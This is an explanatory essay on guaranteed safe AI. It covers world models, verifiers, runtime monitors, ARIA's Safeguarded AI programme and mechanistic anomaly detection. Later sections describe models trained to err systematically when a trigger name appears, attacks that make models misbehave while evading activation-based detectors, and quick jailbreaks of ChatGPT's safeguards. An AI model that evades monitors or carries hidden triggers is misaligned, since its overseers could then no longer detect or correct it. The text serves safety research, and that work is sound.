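Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone gives too little assurance for safety-critical AI, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three components:

1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
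2. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A world model lets a specification cover outcomes as well as outputs, as in the proofs about the racing car. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much harder cases. For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier would check that a sequence's risk stayed below a set limit. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect.

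People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should prove safety for each one. This is sound but can be very restrictive. Suppose the set includes a pedestrian running in any direction at 5 m/s. The car in the earlier braking example needs 3.9 seconds to react and stop from 20 m/s, and in that time the pedestrian can cover nearly 20 metres. The car would have to slow down for anybody within that distance of its lane.

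Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to assume that the distribution of inputs will shift, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. They recommend a monitor that detects signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This design is much like the Simplex architecture, except that the monitor checks the accuracy of the world model.

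### How errors in the world model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | One step a second for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | almost 0 |
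| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.1% |

The true probability of safety may be much higher, because the formula treats every model error as harmful. But the table shows how accurate the model has to be before a proof guarantees much about a system that runs all day.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 1,000. Renewal reduces the risk only if engineers use what they have observed to correct the model.

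A monitor can help more. If it catches nine in ten model errors in time, and the backup always works, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The guarantee over 1,000 steps then rises from 36.8% to 90.5%. However, someone has to justify the nine-in-ten figure for errors that nobody foresaw. The combined risk bound for fallbacks had the same weakness.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

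The British research agency ARIA has been funding work on this proposal since 2024. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could run physical systems under quantitative guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

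The programme has since changed course. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He concluded that ARIA no longer needed a dedicated team to train AI for the programme, because most of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools, according to the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

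ARIA also dropped a planned second phase on physical systems. The programme had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now regards that assumption as false. A gatekeeper offers no protection against people who run an open model without one.

The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write proofs that a small, trusted program can check, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. In 2025 Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. The plan still includes run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence, with a program checking whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment.

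ARIA does not list a failure of world models among its reasons for the change, so the change is not evidence against the proposal. But ARIA has moved to the area where world models are easiest to write, because engineers can define exactly what a program should do with each message it receives. Ammann also points to a good precedent, an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter. The first-phase projects on physical systems continue, but the larger trial planned to follow them will not happen.

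### Can proofs cover the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to programs and other systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal bugs, but the tool proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of these missions have failed, so removing every software fault would only cut the failure rate to about 40%.

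Dickson sees two main obstacles to a good enough world model. The first is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive such guarantees. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The second is missing data about the starting conditions. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with perfect physics, the starting conditions would have to be inferred from observations, but Dickson complains that they don't discuss the problem further.

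Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied that engineers don't have to predict arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. A proof also doesn't always need a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can ever move, so nobody has to simulate the motion to prove that limit. To make a DNA synthesis machine safer, engineers could design it to reject every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a responsible authority. They would then prove that the machine enforces this rule, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

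This is a strong reply for the synthesis machine, since Dickson had set a much harder task than necessary. But that task came from the 2024 paper, which includes an AI that verifies whether the risk of any given sequence is below a limit. Omohundro's signature check does not do this.

The signature check also holds up well under drift in what customers order. The machine requires a signature for every order, so a change in the orders cannot break the proof. But if biologists discover that a sequence they considered harmless is dangerous, old signatures for it become wrong, even though the machine still works exactly as proved. This is drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and a monitor inside the machine would not detect it.

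Omohundro also argues that testing fails against adversaries, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the system fail and can submit them every time. The same objection applies to any monitor that relies on statistics from normal use. A proof covers every input in its stated region, including the ones an attacker would choose.

However, the attacker can look for places where the world model is wrong. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros remains valid, but the computer no longer behaves as the proof assumes. Omohundro uses this example himself and concludes that engineers should extend their formal models down to the electronics. That would stop this attack, but to rule out similar ones, engineers would need to know that no layer missing from the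 model matters.

Dickson also raises the practical problem that a customer can't easily tell whether a machine or an online chatbot is the one described in a proof. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges.

### Does a monitor justify the world model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises a more basic objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which is that a developer with a proof still has to convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", he writes. He would prefer developers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

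Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge explicit assumptions, though they may still be false. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, people must be able to model the world accurately enough. This argument seems weaker, because an AI could do great harm with plans that usually fail, and its knowledge of the world may be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

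A program can monitor the world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. This does not fully settle the matter, but it can guarantee a limit on false alarms. To do so, the monitor applies the betting test described earlier to the world model's probabilities, which requires no further model.

Missed detections, by contrast, depend on what the monitor can observe, which errors it is designed to detect, and how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Anyone making the safety case has to model all three.

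Suppose the world model's estimate of the chance of a serious accident is one in a million per action, but the true chance is one in 10,000. A monitor that bets on the true figure multiplies its capital by 100 after an accident and loses about 0.01% of it after every other action. With the alarm again set at a capital of 20, the monitor will usually raise it at the first accident, which happens after 10,000 actions on average. Because it can't raise the alarm before an accident happens, the monitor is acceptable for minor accidents but useless for a catastrophe.

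To raise an alarm earlier, the monitor must track harmless warning signs, such as near misses, and choosing those signs requires a theory of how accidents happen. The monitor also needs reliable observations, which the knocked sensor in the corridor example did not provide. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that sensor noise and data shifts inevitably carry over into world models built from perception. It recommends that components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that later components don't treat a doubtful observation as fact.

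Monitoring needs a model of its own, but that model can be much smaller than the one it checks. The satellite monitor of Henzinger and colleagues needed a model of how the satellite moves, but not of how its controller works. A fallback that stops a car depends on the brakes and the road surface, but not on predicting where other drivers want to go. Where a small model is enough, monitoring answers much of Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

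Monitoring does much less to make up for a wrong world model in a general AI system than in a narrower one. Refusing to answer is often a safe fallback for a chatbot, but deciding when to refuse may require knowledge of almost any subject. If the system outputs a dangerous DNA sequence or flawed software, the evidence that the world model was wrong may arrive weeks later, too late for a fallback to prevent the harm.

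### The size of language models

Verifiers also can't yet handle these networks. Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a very small model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully verify. The largest network in the main track of the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool struggled with vision transformers that had fewer than 80,000. Language models are also transformers. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a hobbyist's computer, has 58 times as many parameters as the largest main-track network and 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

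Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because many of the properties people want to prove are false. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. No verifier can prove that a model never gives harmful answers if some prompts produce them. It is also unclear how to write the specification. Dickson points out that an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so whether an answer is harmful can depend on what the reader does with it.

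A more promising approach is to leave the large model unverified and prove things about what it produces. An AI can write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and a small checker can confirm the proof, so we don't have to trust the AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which researchers automatically turned a trained network's method into ordinary code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. Input drift can't break such a proof, because it covers every possible input.

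This works for addition because mathematicians have defined it exactly. Hatfield-Dodds supports using verified software wherever it performs well, but he doubts it will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For those tasks, developers still need a way to supervise the network itself. They can, for example, read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

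### Alarms for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors the computation inside a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2022. The method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted data, on which people are confident that the network behaves well.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and internal values, of why it behaves that way on these data.
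3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the output. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

One of ARC's examples is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may make the same prediction, but the usual explanation for it no longer holds.

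The two-unit network shows how this differs from monitors that record ranges of values. On the original square, y is positive because the first unit outputs at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.2. The range monitor built from the same square accepts only values in [0.8, 1.2] for the first unit and [0, 0.2] for the second.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | y | Range monitor | Does the explanation hold? |
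|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Accepts | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Alarm | Yes |
| (2.0, 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | Alarm | No |

The second input is unfamiliar, but y is positive for the usual reason, so the new method avoids a false alarm. For the third input, y is positive only because one large value slightly exceeds another, and the method raises an alarm even though the answer is still "positive".

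In this small network the explanation is a proof. For larger networks, ARC is trying to develop heuristic arguments, which are less strict than proofs. In a heuristic argument, researchers may assume that two quantities are unrelated, then revise the argument if somebody finds a connection. For example, if each of two units is on for half of all inputs, they would start by assuming that both are on at once for a quarter of inputs.

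Experiments so far have mostly used simpler substitutes for an explanation. In 2023 Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. A detector trained on normal internal values separated truthful from untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 95%. This result is encouraging, but the detector measured how unusual the values were, much like the Mahalanobis distance, and did not explain the answers, so it shares the limits of other out-of-distribution detectors.

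Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can also evade such detectors, often making a language model misbehave while its internal values look normal. Their attacks could often cut one type of monitor's detection rate from 100% to 0% while still working 90% of the time. A real explanation should be harder to fool, because it has to account for the output rather than just describe typical values.

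Detection also has theoretical limits. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker changes what a function does on a secret, randomly chosen input, and a defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. They proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for every function that a reasonably small program computes. The proof relies on deliberately scrambled programs, so detection could still work on networks trained in the ordinary way.

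Drift would cause problems even with perfect explanations. A network may handle a new kind of input correctly but in a new way, which would raise a false alarm. Drift that changes only the correct answers would raise no alarm, because the network would still produce its old answers in the old way.

The most immediate obstacle is that researchers can't yet fully explain even networks far smaller than the ones verifiers handle. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as an open challenge to explain them.
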